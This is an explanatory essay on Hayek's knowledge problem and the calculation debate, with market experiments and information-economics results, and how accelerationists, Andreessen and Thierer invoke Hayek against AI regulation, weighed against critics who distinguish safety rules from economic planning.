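# Hayek's knowledge problem as an argument against steering AI development

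## What is the knowledge problem?

The knowledge problem is a claim in economics that goes back to the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992). Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among all the people in it, and that no authority can gather it in one place. He concluded that a society does better to leave most economic decisions to those people and let market prices coordinate them. He developed this argument between 1937 and 1945 to oppose socialist planning. Some opponents of AI regulation have since argued that nobody can know enough about artificial intelligence to steer it, so governments should not try. Their critics answer that setting a safety rule is different from planning an economy, and that market prices may not reflect dangers to third parties.

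Effective accelerationists are among those who argue this way. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and whose members favour the fastest possible technological development. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some technology investors hold similar views to the accelerationists, including Marc Andreessen, who invoked Hayek's knowledge problem in a 2023 manifesto. The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, using vast amounts of computing power, and people use the same model to write software, look up medical questions or do research. The frontier moves quickly, so a law that listed particular models would soon be out of date.

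### The socialist calculation debate

After the First World War, as a socialist state took shape in Russia, some writers, including the Viennese philosopher and economist Otto Neurath, hoped to run an economy without money. The economist Ludwig von Mises set out to answer Neurath in a 1920 article and started an argument that has gone on for a century. Boettke, Candela and Truitt, economists who side with Hayek, recount how it began in their 2024 history, *The Socialist Calculation Debate*.

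Mises granted that a planner can see that more wine is better than less, but he argued that the planner cannot value the means of production so directly. Suppose the state is thinking of building a railway. The line would make transport cheaper, but it would use up iron, coal, machines and many kinds of labour. To find out whether the savings exceed the costs, the planner needs a single unit in which to add them all up. Money prices supply that unit in a market economy, but machines and coal have prices only because separate owners buy and sell them. Where the state owns every mine and factory, no such trade takes place, so these goods have no prices. The state can still order the railway, but it cannot calculate whether the railway is worth building.

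Mises also saw limits to the argument. In an economy where nothing changed, planners could keep repeating what had worked before. Prices also leave out some things people care about. The builder of a waterworks cannot put the beauty of a spoiled waterfall into the accounts, except as lost tourist trade. Mises thought people could weigh such things directly, without calculation.

The best-known reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange, whose *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) accepted that planners need prices and proposed that they set the prices themselves. Under this "market socialism", as Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes it, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices for them. Consumers would still spend their wages as they liked, and workers would still choose their jobs. Factory managers would have to treat the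 board's prices for machines and materials as fixed, produce as cheaply as possible, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The board would lower the price of a good if stocks piled up and raise it if they ran out. Lange thought that repeated trial and error would correct even a random set of starting prices.

Lange expected such a system to be as efficient as capitalism, without its monopolies and slumps. He wrote that socialists ought to put up a statue of Mises, because his "powerful challenge" had forced them to take economic accounting seriously (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Mises An Annotated Bibliography*). Many economists concluded that Lange had won the debate. Boettke and colleagues recall that Robert Heilbroner, who studied economics in the 1930s, shared that view until 1990, when he wrote that Mises had been right. Heilbroner's evidence was the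 Soviet economy, which counts heavily against Soviet planning but rather less against Lange's scheme, because the Soviet Union never adopted it.

Hayek's own contribution began with a puzzle about what economists call equilibrium, a state in which everybody's plans fit together. For example, brickmakers make bricks for a certain number of houses, plumbers prepare materials for the same number, and buyers save up for the same number, so all of them can do what they intended. Economists usually explained this fit by assuming that everybody already knows everything relevant. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, objected that this assumes away what needs explaining, which is how people who each hold a few scraps of knowledge come to make plans that match. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of labour.

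Hayek responded directly to Lange in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948). He conceded that trial and error might work if conditions stayed the same for long enough, but argued that in a real economy they change daily, so what matters is how fast people can adjust. He compared Lange's scheme to an army in which no soldier may move except by special command and by the exact distance that headquarters has ordered. He also pointed to goods made to order, such as ships, buildings and heavy machinery, which have no standing price for a board to raise or lower. The board would have to review every possible supplier's estimates each time somebody wanted a ship.

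The argument got its most famous form five years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945). If we know what everyone wants and what means are available, Hayek wrote, finding the best use of those means is a matter of logic. But the data "are never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". An economist can write down everyone's tastes and every method of production as data, but in a real society those facts exist only as bits of knowledge in many heads, incomplete and often contradictory. For Hayek, the task is to make good use of knowledge that nobody has as a whole.

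Everyone plans, so the dispute was over who should do the planning. Hayek defined central planning as one authority directing a whole economy according to one plan, and competition as planning by many separate people. His answer to the knowledge problem was the price system, which lets a manufacturer adjust to a shortage of tin without learning what caused it.

### Kinds of knowledge

Hayek's argument rests on a distinction between scientific knowledge and what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. Scientific knowledge consists of general laws, and Hayek granted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of it. Knowledge of time and place consists of particular local facts that change. Hayek's examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty, and an estate agent who knows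 about little except temporary opportunities. Neither has a theory that others lack, but they put to use ships and houses that would otherwise be wasted.

Such knowledge quickly goes out of date. Statistics also leave it out, because they group together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

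Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder uses but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a Streetwise Professor blog post about central planning, gives the example of factory workers who find out what a new machine can do by using it. Much of what they learn stays in their heads. A shipper could telephone a ministry to report an empty hold, but the ship might leave before an official had dealt with that call and thousands of others. The factory workers' difficulty is different, because they could not explain much of what they know over the telephone.

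How much of Hayek's argument depends on tacit knowledge is debatable. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, a sympathetic survey of his thought, treats it as central, arguing that planners cannot concentrate practical knowledge in one brain, human or mechanical, because it consists of habits and skills. This reading fits Hayek's later writings, in which he argued that people follow rules they could never fully state, better than it fits the 1945 essay. The essay never uses the word "tacit", and most of its examples are facts that somebody could report, although Hayek does remark on how much people have to learn on the job after finishing their training.

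### Three claims under one name

People who appeal to the knowledge problem often run together three claims, and different evidence would count against each.

One problem for a central planner is that there is too much to compute. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto worked out how many equations a planner would have to solve for an economy of just 100 people and 700 goods, in a passage that Hayek quoted in 1940. Each person accounts for 700 equations, 699 for balancing the other goods against the one used as a yardstick and one for staying within a budget. That makes 70,000. Matching supply and demand adds only 699, because the last market balances automatically when the others do, so the total is 70,699. With *m* people and *n* goods the number is *mn* + *n* − 1, so forty million people and 5,000 goods would require about 200 billion equations.

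Pareto thought that only a market could solve such a system of equations. The economist Duncan Foley pointed out in 2020 that computers have weakened that argument considerably. But Pareto had assumed that the planner already knew everyone's tastes and all the conditions of production, an assumption he himself called absurd, and a faster computer would not supply that knowledge. Hayek put little weight on the number of equations, and Boettke and colleagues stress that his point was not about computation.

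Another claim is that people cannot send the knowledge to the centre quickly enough or in enough detail. When a machine part runs short in a market, buyers and sellers change its price as soon as they notice. Under Lange's scheme, as Hayek described it, managers would first send in reports, officials would check them and resolve contradictions, and the board would then notify everyone who used the part or might use a substitute. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, because a separate price for every place and quality would make the list practically endless. A manager with a sudden local shortage would therefore have no local price to justify paying extra to end it quickly. Hayek was sure this disadvantage was very large, though he called its size a matter of practical judgment. Better communications would reduce it, at least for knowledge that people can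 put into words.

The remaining claim is that some of the knowledge exists only because people compete. Hayek argued that someone has to discover the cheapest way to make a thing, sometimes almost from day to day, although economists draw cost curves as if somebody already had the figures. The person who discovers it is often not the one in charge of the existing plant. In a competitive market, an outsider with a cheaper method can set up at their own risk and undersell everyone else. If a board fixes prices, the outsider has to convince the board first, without the trial that would have shown whether the method was cheaper. Boettke and colleagues conclude that no advance in computing can help, because the knowledge does not yet exist for a computer to collect.

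This claim is the hardest to overcome, but it is also the narrowest, because it applies only to what competition reveals. Firms that compete on price have good reason to look for cheaper methods, but they may have no reason to look for other things a society would like to know.

Hayek's argument doesn't depend on officials being lazy or corrupt. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that socialist managers would be as capable and as keen to keep costs down as the average capitalist. So if the argument holds for AI, it applies to honest and clever regulators too.

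It is less clear how strong a conclusion Hayek's argument supports. In 1940 he accepted that a board that knew everything and could change every price at once was logically possible, but he argued that no real board would perform nearly as well as the market. The survey *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* restates this comparison as a claim of impossibility. Anyone who argues that nobody can know enough to steer AI must either defend the impossibility claim or show that, in the case at hand, regulators would do worse than the market would without them.

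### What "steering" can mean

Steering AI can mean any deliberate attempt to influence the direction, pace or safety of its development. This includes at least four activities, which require very different amounts of knowledge.

Hayek's argument applies in full to central planning, in which a government directs the whole economy. If AI were planned this way, officials would decide how many chips to make, which firms should get them and what those firms should produce. A proposal to regulate AI need not involve such planning.

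A government could instead choose the technology's research path, for example by funding one type of AI system and forbidding another because officials expect the first to be safer or more useful. They would have to guess which ideas will work before anyone has tried them. Hayek's essays on prices hardly address this problem. Polanyi's case against the planning of science is more relevant. As *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* presents it, research would stall if scientists had to confine themselves to what they can already state explicitly.

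Authorities need less knowledge to set general rules for developers. A general rule is a law announced beforehand that applies equally to everyone and names no particular person or outcome. A legislature might require anyone who trains a model above a certain size to test it for listed dangers and report serious accidents. Lawmakers would need to know which harms matter and roughly how to recognise them, but not how to build the model or the cheapest way to comply. They could still choose a bad rule, such as a size threshold that burdens harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones.

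Finally, an agency could decide case by case what a company may build or release. Each refusal would be a command, meaning an order to a particular firm. The developer would be much like Hayek's outsider, who has to win over an authority before trying anything. But the agency would have to judge whether a model endangers people who never bought it, whereas Lange's board had to judge whether a method was cheaper, which customers would otherwise have settled by buying.

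Proposals do not always fit neatly under one of these headings. A licence that an agency must grant to everyone who passes a published test works much like a general rule, whereas a licence that depends on an official's opinion of each model is a series of commands. A ban on training any model above a stated size is harder to classify. It applies to everyone, so it has the form of a general rule, but above that size it would end the trial and error on which Hayek's argument depends.

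## How do prices put scattered knowledge to use?

Hayek's best-known illustration is a shortage of tin. A mine may have closed, or somebody may have found a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, less tin is left for everyone else and its price rises. The higher price gives firms that use tin a reason to use less, and Hayek thought it very significant that they need not know why tin became scarcer. He called this a marvel, and said he chose the word to shock readers out of taking prices for granted.

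### The tin example in numbers

Hayek gave no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Three firms each use one tonne of tin a month. A solder maker would lose $50,000 without its tonne, because no other metal will do. A cannery could switch to glass jars at an extra cost of $35,000. A workshop that casts pewter mugs would lose $24,000 in profit. These sums are the most each firm would pay for a tonne. Mines supply three tonnes a month at $20,000 each, so all three firms buy.

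Then a mine floods, and only two tonnes reach the market. At $20,000 there are three buyers for two tonnes, so whichever firm is about to miss out offers a little more. The price climbs until, just above $24,000, the pewter workshop drops out because it would lose money on its mugs. The other two firms get the tin at a price somewhere between $24,000 and $35,000, say $26,000.

The shortage has cost the three firms $24,000 in lost production, the smallest loss possible with two tonnes of tin. If an official had instead given each firm two-thirds of a tonne, they would have lost about $36,000 in total, assuming each firm's loss is proportional to the tin it lacks. If the official had served firms in order of arrival, the solder maker might have gone without and lost $50,000. Yet nobody in the market knew all three firms' potential losses. The workshop's owner knew only the workshop's, and may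 never have heard of the flood.

Other people adjust too. Suppose a scrap dealer can recover a tonne of tin from old circuit boards for $22,000. This was not worth doing at the old price, but it is at $26,000. Once the dealer's tonne is on sale, the price of tin falls to between $22,000 and $24,000 and the workshop can cast mugs again. Without the dealer, the workshop might have switched to steel and slightly raised the price of steel for everyone else. Hayek described how such changes spread to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made from tin.

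To get the same result, a planner would have had to learn whether the solder maker could use another metal, what jars would cost the cannery, and how many the glassworks could spare. The planner would also have needed to know how many mugs the workshop had promised to deliver and whether its customers would wait, and to find the scrap dealer, who doesn't use tin and might not be on anyone's list. Many of the answers would be wrong by the following month.

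The firms would also have had reason to exaggerate their need, since overstating it to an official would cost them nothing. This makes the planner's job harder, though Hayek's argument does not depend on it. In the market, the workshop cannot pretend that a tonne is worth $40,000 to it without risking having to pay that much. If the planner dropped the questionnaire, asked each firm for the most it would pay, and held it to the answer, the planner would be running an auction and therefore using prices.

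The price in the example reflects what people can afford as well as what they need, so a rich collector of pewter could outbid a poor hospital. It also reflects only the wishes of people who buy and sell. Hayek himself acknowledged that the system works less well as prices become more rigid. If a law had held tin at $20,000, all three firms would have kept ordering a tonne and the scrap dealer would not have entered the market.

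### Tests with real traders

Knowing that the price will settle between $24,000 and $35,000 doesn't explain how people find it. Economics textbooks have long relied on an imaginary auctioneer, who calls out prices and lets nobody trade until supply equals demand. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, calls this a fiction that has little to do with how most markets operate. In 1955, the economist Vernon Smith began experiments with university students to see what happens without the auctioneer.

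*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith 1962) reports experiments in which half the students were buyers and half were sellers. Each buyer's card showed the highest price they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller's card showed the lowest price they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Two people who made a deal sat out the rest of the round, and everyone started the next round with the same cards. Economists call this a double auction, because buyers and sellers both name prices.

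In the first experiment there were eleven buyers and eleven sellers, with cards from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply and demand crossed at $2.00, so theory predicted six trades at about that price. The average price was $1.80 in the first round and $1.86 in the second, then $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03 in the next three. In the last round six pairs traded, and they were the twelve people predicted to trade. The cards also allowed eleven trades with no gain for anybody, if the $3.25 buyer had bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller and so on down the list.

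Another experiment was closer to the tin example, because Smith changed the conditions halfway through. A class of graduate students had settled on a price of about $3.12 when he handed out new buyers' cards that raised demand. The students could see that something had changed, but Smith did not tell them what. In theory, the price should have risen to $3.45. It immediately jumped past that to an average of $3.68, and two sellers whose costs were too high for the new market still sold. By the next round the average had fallen to $3.52, and neither of them could find a buyer.

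Prices did not always reach the level theory predicted. When every seller had the same minimum of $3.10, the sellers held out for about 20 cents more until Smith repeated the experiment with small cash payments. He concluded that a market tends strongly towards the predicted price if somebody prevents collusion and makes every bid, offer and deal public. A later set of experiments supports the worry about power. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, prices consistently strayed from the competitive level when some traders had market power, even if everybody knew everybody else's values and costs.

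Twenty years later, Smith's *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982, reprinted 1991) tied these results to Hayek. It examined what Smith called the "Hayek hypothesis", that people can obtain the gains from trade even if each knows only his or her own circumstances and nobody directs the market. Smith set this against two rival views, one that a market needs so many traders that none can affect the price, the other that traders must know supply and demand beforehand. The laboratory evidence favoured Hayek. According to the teaching site EconPort, double auctions reliably reached the competitive price with as few as three or four sellers, and traders did not need to know one another's values or costs.

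Smith wondered whether this would hold outside the laboratory. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht (2022), in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, collected the field experiments that economists have run since. The measure is efficiency, the share of the largest possible total gain that traders obtain. The economist John List ran markets at sports memorabilia conventions, with twelve dealers selling from their own tables and twelve visitors walking around and haggling. List assigned the values and costs privately, as Smith had done. Efficiency averaged 90 per cent over 90 sessions, and 95 per cent in the third to fifth rounds. Among children under thirteen, it was 69 per cent overall but 87 per cent in the last two rounds.

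There were exceptions. In one small test, markets captured the smallest share of the possible gain, 82 per cent, when buyers and sellers were both experienced, though List ran only one session of each kind. When four sellers could meet privately to fix prices, some of them raised their own profits and reduced the total gain. There is also no agreed standard for how much of the possible gain a market should capture. Hayek never set one, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues admit that the usual benchmark of 90 per cent is arbitrary.

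### Traders who bid at random

Smith's students were trying to make a profit, but Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder found, more or less by accident, that traders don't need to. Sunder was teaching a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. His students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so he and Gode gave them one with a single line of code.

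Gode and Sunder set up markets with six buyers and six sellers, in which supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86. Human traders soon settled on prices in the low eighties. They then replaced all twelve people with copies of their program, which had no memory and did not learn. The only restriction was that no copy could propose a deal at a loss, so each seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer offered a random price between zero and the value of the good to it. Prices varied more than they had with human traders but still came close to the predicted level, and efficiency was about 99 per cent, virtually the same as with people.

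Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in the software. They found plenty of bugs, but none changed the result, which they then explained mathematically. A double auction matches the highest bid with the lowest ask first, and those usually come from the buyers who value the good most and the sellers who can supply it most cheaply. In a very simple model of such a market, expected efficiency never fell below about 80 per cent. Gode and Sunder published the findings in 1993 and called their programs "zero-intelligence" traders.

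When Gode and Sunder let the programs trade at a loss, prices no longer settled down. So prices had settled mostly because of the auction's rules and the ban on trading at a loss. This supports Hayek's claim that people need to know very little. It gives less support to the view that markets work because entrepreneurs are brilliant, and it means that results depend heavily on how someone has written the rules. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that even the 1993 result depends crucially on a small, previously unnoticed detail of the trading procedure.

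None of these experiments compares a market with a planner, the comparison Hayek cared about. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest doing so by letting a committee set the price and varying what its members know and what they stand to gain. Hayek himself thought little of market experiments. Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process*, attribute this to his distrust of efficiency as a measure. To calculate efficiency, the experimenter has to know what the good is worth to every trader, but Hayek believed that people partly find out what things are worth to them by competing. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that prices can coordinate people who already know their own values and costs, but they provide little evidence about whether competition uncovers new knowledge.

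### The fewest possible messages

Economists have also tried to prove that no other system could manage with less communication than a competitive market. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter published the main theorem in 1974, and James Jordan added to it in 1982. In their model, somebody posts a proposal for who gets what. Each person checks it against their own tastes and supplies, without seeing anyone else's, and it goes ahead if everyone agrees. In a competitive market, the proposal is a list of prices and trades, which requires *N*(*L* − 1) separate numbers for *N* people and *L* goods.

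For Pareto's economy of 100 people and 700 goods, that makes 69,900 numbers, or 699 per person. Telling a planner everything would take far more. Each person would have to explain how they rank every possible combination of the 700 goods, and in general no fixed quantity of numbers is enough for that. An outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Mount and Reiter proved that no decentralised procedure can guarantee an efficient outcome with fewer numbers than the market uses. Jordan proved that, among procedures that leave nobody worse off than before, the competitive market is the only one that needs so few.

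The proof rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that people care only about the goods they themselves receive, which rules out cases like a smelter whose smoke drifts over a neighbour's garden. It also assumes that everyone takes prices as given and responds to them honestly, and that the cost per unit does not keep falling as output grows. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the theorem from pure trade to economies with production but keeps this last restriction. Frontier AI fits it badly, because a developer spends heavily on training a model and very little on making another copy.

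The theorem also leaves out time. Mount and Reiter counted the numbers people need to confirm that a set of prices works, but ignored the rounds of haggling it takes to find those prices. Hayek thought speed of adjustment mattered most, and the theorem doesn't support his argument about speed. The result also depends on how one defines using little information. In *On the informational size of message spaces*, Walker compared several definitions and found that the theorem holds under some, including the one he considered most natural, but is false under others.

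The theorem also doesn't show that the market has to be private. *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation* (Chander, 1983) found that a procedure based on the economist Fred Taylor's ideas for a socialist economy needs no more communication than any comparable procedure. Lange's price-setting board would also spare people from reporting everything they know. The theorem therefore supports using prices over collecting all that information directly, but the argument for private markets also needs Hayek's other claims, about how slowly a board reacts and what people discover through competition.

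### If prices revealed everything

The main objection is that prices cannot reveal as much as some of their admirers think. Suppose a trader pays a geologist to find out whether a tin mine is about to flood, hoping to buy tin before the price rises. If the price rose to its proper level as soon as the trader started buying, everyone else could infer the geologist's finding from the price for free, and the trader would have wasted the fee. Knowing this, nobody would hire geologists. But then the price would reflect no research, and someone could profit by hiring a geologist.

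Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned this paradox into a model. Traders can buy a risky asset. They can also pay a fee to learn part of its return in advance, but nobody can learn the remainder. Traders who pay the fee buy more when the news is good, which pushes up the price. The others see only the price, and they cannot be sure whether it rose because of good news or because the asset is scarce. That uncertainty lets the informed traders make some money. As more people pay the fee, the others can infer more from the price and the informed traders' advantage shrinks, until paying and not paying are equally attractive.

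At that point, the share of the variation in the discoverable part that one can infer from the price is

*ρ*² = 1 − (*e*²ᵃᶜ − 1) / *n*

where *c* is the fee, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the discoverable part divided by the variance of the other. If the two parts vary equally, *n* is 1. If *a* and *c* are such that *e*²ᵃᶜ equals 1.25, the price reveals 75 per cent of what the informed traders know. A lower fee raises the figure. Larger random swings in supply, oddly, leave it unchanged, because they make it more profitable to be informed and draw in just enough extra traders to cancel the added confusion.

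If there is no such confusion, and the fee is low enough to be worth paying when nobody else has paid it, the market has no stable outcome. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that there is a basic conflict between spreading information efficiently and rewarding people for finding it. They were arguing against the theory that financial prices fully reflect all available information, and they cited Hayek in support, for the point that markets matter only because information is costly.

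A follower of Hayek can accept nearly all of this. Hayek concedes in his 1945 essay that adjustments are "probably never 'perfect'" in the economist's sense. He was impressed that tens of thousands of people use less tin without an order from anyone, so that "they move in the right direction". In the example above, the workshop gives up tin whether the price settles at $26,000 or $30,000, so the difference matters little. Hayek also saw a role for people who profit from knowing something first, such as the trader who gains from differences in local prices, and Grossman and Stiglitz explain why such people have to exist.

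The reply is a good answer to the charge that prices are imperfect, but it leaves open the harder question of whether people do the right amount of research. In the model, they do research until it stops paying them, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they have not shown that this is the right amount for society. A geologist's report that a mine is flooding is worth money to a tin trader, but a report that the mine is poisoning a river may be worth more to the people downstream and nothing to any trader, in which case the price of tin will not move.

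### What the mechanism needs

The experiments and the tin example in Hayek's 1945 essay depend on several conditions that the essay doesn't list. The price mechanism can fail if any of them is missing.

Prices can do this only if someone owns the good being sold. The solder maker and the cannery got the two tonnes of tin because the mines could refuse lower offers. If the tin had been free to take, whoever reached it first would have taken it, and nobody would have learned which firm needed it most. Mises had made the same point about machines and coal under socialism.

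The owner also has to keep the gains and bear the losses. Gode and Sunder's random traders did almost as well as people when they had to avoid losses, but did badly without that constraint. If the pewter workshop could send its bills to someone else, it would have no reason to stop bidding at $24,000. Owners must pay for harm to outsiders too. A smelter that doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does will sell tin too cheaply, and its customers will use too much.

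Trades must recur for prices to put scattered knowledge to use. Smith's markets needed several rounds to settle, and he wrote that he could not imagine a real market approaching equilibrium unless traders learned from experience in some similar way. He kept conditions steady between rounds so that traders could learn, and admitted that supply and demand are seldom so steady in real markets. In a one-time sale, people have no earlier price to guide them and no later sale in which to correct their mistakes.

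Finally, people have to be able to see mistakes and survive them. A firm may go bankrupt from its mistake, as long as others survive to learn from it. In one of Smith's experiments only the sellers could name prices, and in the first round five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 for something that should have cost about $2.25. They then saw others buy it for as little as $2.00 and refused every high offer after that. The average price stayed slightly below $2.25 for the next three rounds. The mistake cost each of the five about 50 cents in imaginary money, and they could trade again a few minutes later.

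## How is the argument turned against steering AI?

Opponents of AI regulation mostly take from Hayek his conclusion that no authority knows enough to direct a complex system. They seldom discuss how prices work, and they support the conclusion with their own arguments. Some of these are about knowledge, but others are about officials' motives or the danger of concentrated power and would hold even if officials knew everything.

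### Evolution and control theory

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the accelerationists' early texts, never mentions Hayek. It appeared in July 2022 on the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", a pseudonymous account that spread the movement's message. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) recounts that Forbes later identified the person behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder of the computing company Extropic.

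Most of the notes concern thermodynamics. The writers believe that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all result from that tendency. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they also find in the philosopher Nick Land, and they want to speed up the process in line with the "will of the universe". Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help. A reader's comment below the notes illustrates this with a doctor who leaves a cancer patient untreated because the universe wants the nutrients back.

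The case against regulation does not depend on the thermodynamics. Part of it comes from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A controller measures a system, predicts how it will respond, and adjusts it. The writers think regulators fail at every step. Regulators see only part of the society they regulate, and they predict with crude models that cover the immediate effect of a new rule and perhaps one further effect. Information is also lost on its way up a hierarchy. If each of five layers passed on 90 per cent of what mattered (an invented figure), the top would receive 59 per cent. And society is chaotic, so small errors in measurement grow into large errors in prediction. The writers conclude that accurate control is "practically impossible". They add that total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to reduce what they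 saw to models simple enough for people to understand.

Much of this resembles Hayek's claim that people cannot send local knowledge to the centre quickly enough or in enough detail. But Hayek was writing about a board that runs an economy, whereas the notes give "changes in regulations" as an example of top-down intervention. Their argument therefore covers general rules as well, which makes it broader but weaker. Nobody can say where a storm will be in a month, because the weather is chaotic, yet a town can still require roofs that withstand one. The town council only has to know roughly how strong storms get, not when the next will arrive. So although chaos is a good reason to doubt that officials can guide an economy to a chosen state, it is a much weaker reason to doubt that they can set limits on what people do along the way.

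The rest of the notes' case comes from an evolutionary theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which implies that average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within a population. Suppose half an industry grows at 2 per cent a year and the other half at 10. The average starts at 6 per cent and rises as the faster firms come to make up more of the industry. At first it rises by 0.16 percentage points a year, which is the variance of the growth rates (0.04 squared, or 0.0016). If a regulation made every firm use the same method and grow at 6 per cent, the average would stay at 6. The writers therefore think "over-regulating" a technology slows progress, and they would let people find out through a free market what each new technology is good for.

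In the theorem, the fittest is whatever multiplies fastest, which may not be what people want. A firm that grows at 10 per cent because other people bear the damage it does raises average fitness just as much as a firm that grows at the same rate because its product is better. The theorem also doesn't show how much regulation is too much. The writers themselves accept that hierarchies of control are part of a civilisation's intelligence, as long as they keep adapting.

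### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), names Hayek in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and writes that the knowledge problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system". He says the people closest to the buyer have all the real information and the centre "knows nothing".

The passage is about economic systems and comes from the manifesto's section on markets. Andreessen discusses AI later, under the heading "Intelligence", and makes a different argument there. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He therefore says that slowing it down "will cost lives", and he calls the deaths it could have prevented "a form of murder". This argument depends on a confident forecast of AI's benefits, not on how knowledge is distributed.

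Two later passages extend the knowledge problem to AI, though only by implication. In a list of values, Andreessen favours "local knowledge" and decisions by people with actual information, and opposes "playing God". He uses the phrase again in a list of enemies, accusing unelected experts with abstract theories of "playing God with everyone else's lives" while suffering none of the consequences. That list also includes central planning, deceleration and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence it is safe. Just before the list, Andreessen counts "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a sixty-year campaign against technology. Together, these passages suggest that people who want to slow AI down for safety's sake are planners without local knowledge.

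Andreessen asserts this without arguing for it. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and likened the manifesto to a religious creed. Hayek's claim was more modest, since he granted that experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. Andreessen also says that the people closest to the buyer have the relevant knowledge. They are well placed to decide which features a chatbot should have, but they have no special knowledge of harm to people who never bought it.

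The day after the manifesto came out, Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, objected that the sentence about Hayek is true only for "a vapid definition" of "centralized". Munger pointed out that large hierarchical organisations run much of any modern economy, and used an image from the economist Herbert Simon to illustrate this. A visitor from Mars looks through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market trades as red lines between them. Most of the view is green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because nearly everyone is an employee. A frontier AI company is one of those green areas, and its managers can decide how much computing power each team gets without holding an auction.

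Hayek's definition of central planning survives this objection because he meant a single plan for a whole economy, whereas a firm that plans badly can lose its customers to one that plans better. Andreessen's wording is harder to defend. If "centralized" covers any decision made from the top, it also describes companies, and plenty of them do well. If it covers only the planning of whole economies, the passage doesn't apply to a law that requires safety tests. Munger himself proposes banning language models that use first-person pronouns. An official could enforce this ban, whatever its merits, without knowing how to build a model or what customers want.

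Munger also suggests a motive, which is that a firm with money in AI does not want the government to regulate it. That may be true, but an argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it.

James Pethokoukis defended Andreessen in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. Journalists had called the manifesto bad libertarian economics. Pethokoukis replied that every textbook contains its main claim about growth, which is that new technology raises productivity and productivity raises incomes over the long run. He quoted Paul Krugman, who is not a libertarian, making the same point. He is right about this. He then quoted Andreessen's description of the market as a "discovery machine" to explain why free enterprise produces so much new technology, but stopped just before the paragraph on Hayek. His defence therefore supports markets as a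 source of growth but leaves open whether regulators know enough to make safety rules. Pethokoukis also gives government "a big role", for instance in basic research that businesses tend not to do. Officials who fund research have to choose among projects, which is a mild form of choosing the research path.

Andreessen's firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation from October 2023.

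### Whose values?

In September 2026, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, applied Hayek directly to AI safety in a City Journal article, *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. He criticizes alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. Thierer finds "echoes of the old economic calculation debate" in the current one. Planners once treated society as a mathematical problem with a solution, and he thinks people who want governments to ensure alignment are repeating the mistake. He quotes Hayek's Nobel lecture on the "pretence of knowledge" and asks, "Aligned with whose values? Imposed by whose authority?"

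The comparison doesn't fit how AI companies align their own models. A company that tries to stop its model from lying is working on its product's quality, as a carmaker does when it improves the brakes. Its engineers mostly train the model on examples and people's ratings, test it, and train it again, rather than solving an equation for human values.

Thierer's questions are a stronger objection to a government that sets values for everyone. If a law dictated how every chatbot answered questions about abortion, officials would have to rank values that citizens rank differently. Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), thought a planned economy would force a government to do this. But much safety work concerns things that nearly everybody opposes, such as a model that deceives its operators or helps someone make a pathogen. It hardly matters whose values a rule follows in those cases, though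 people still disagree about how likely the danger is and whether the rule would prevent it. If governments stay out, a few companies will decide what their models refuse to do, although customers can switch to another model.

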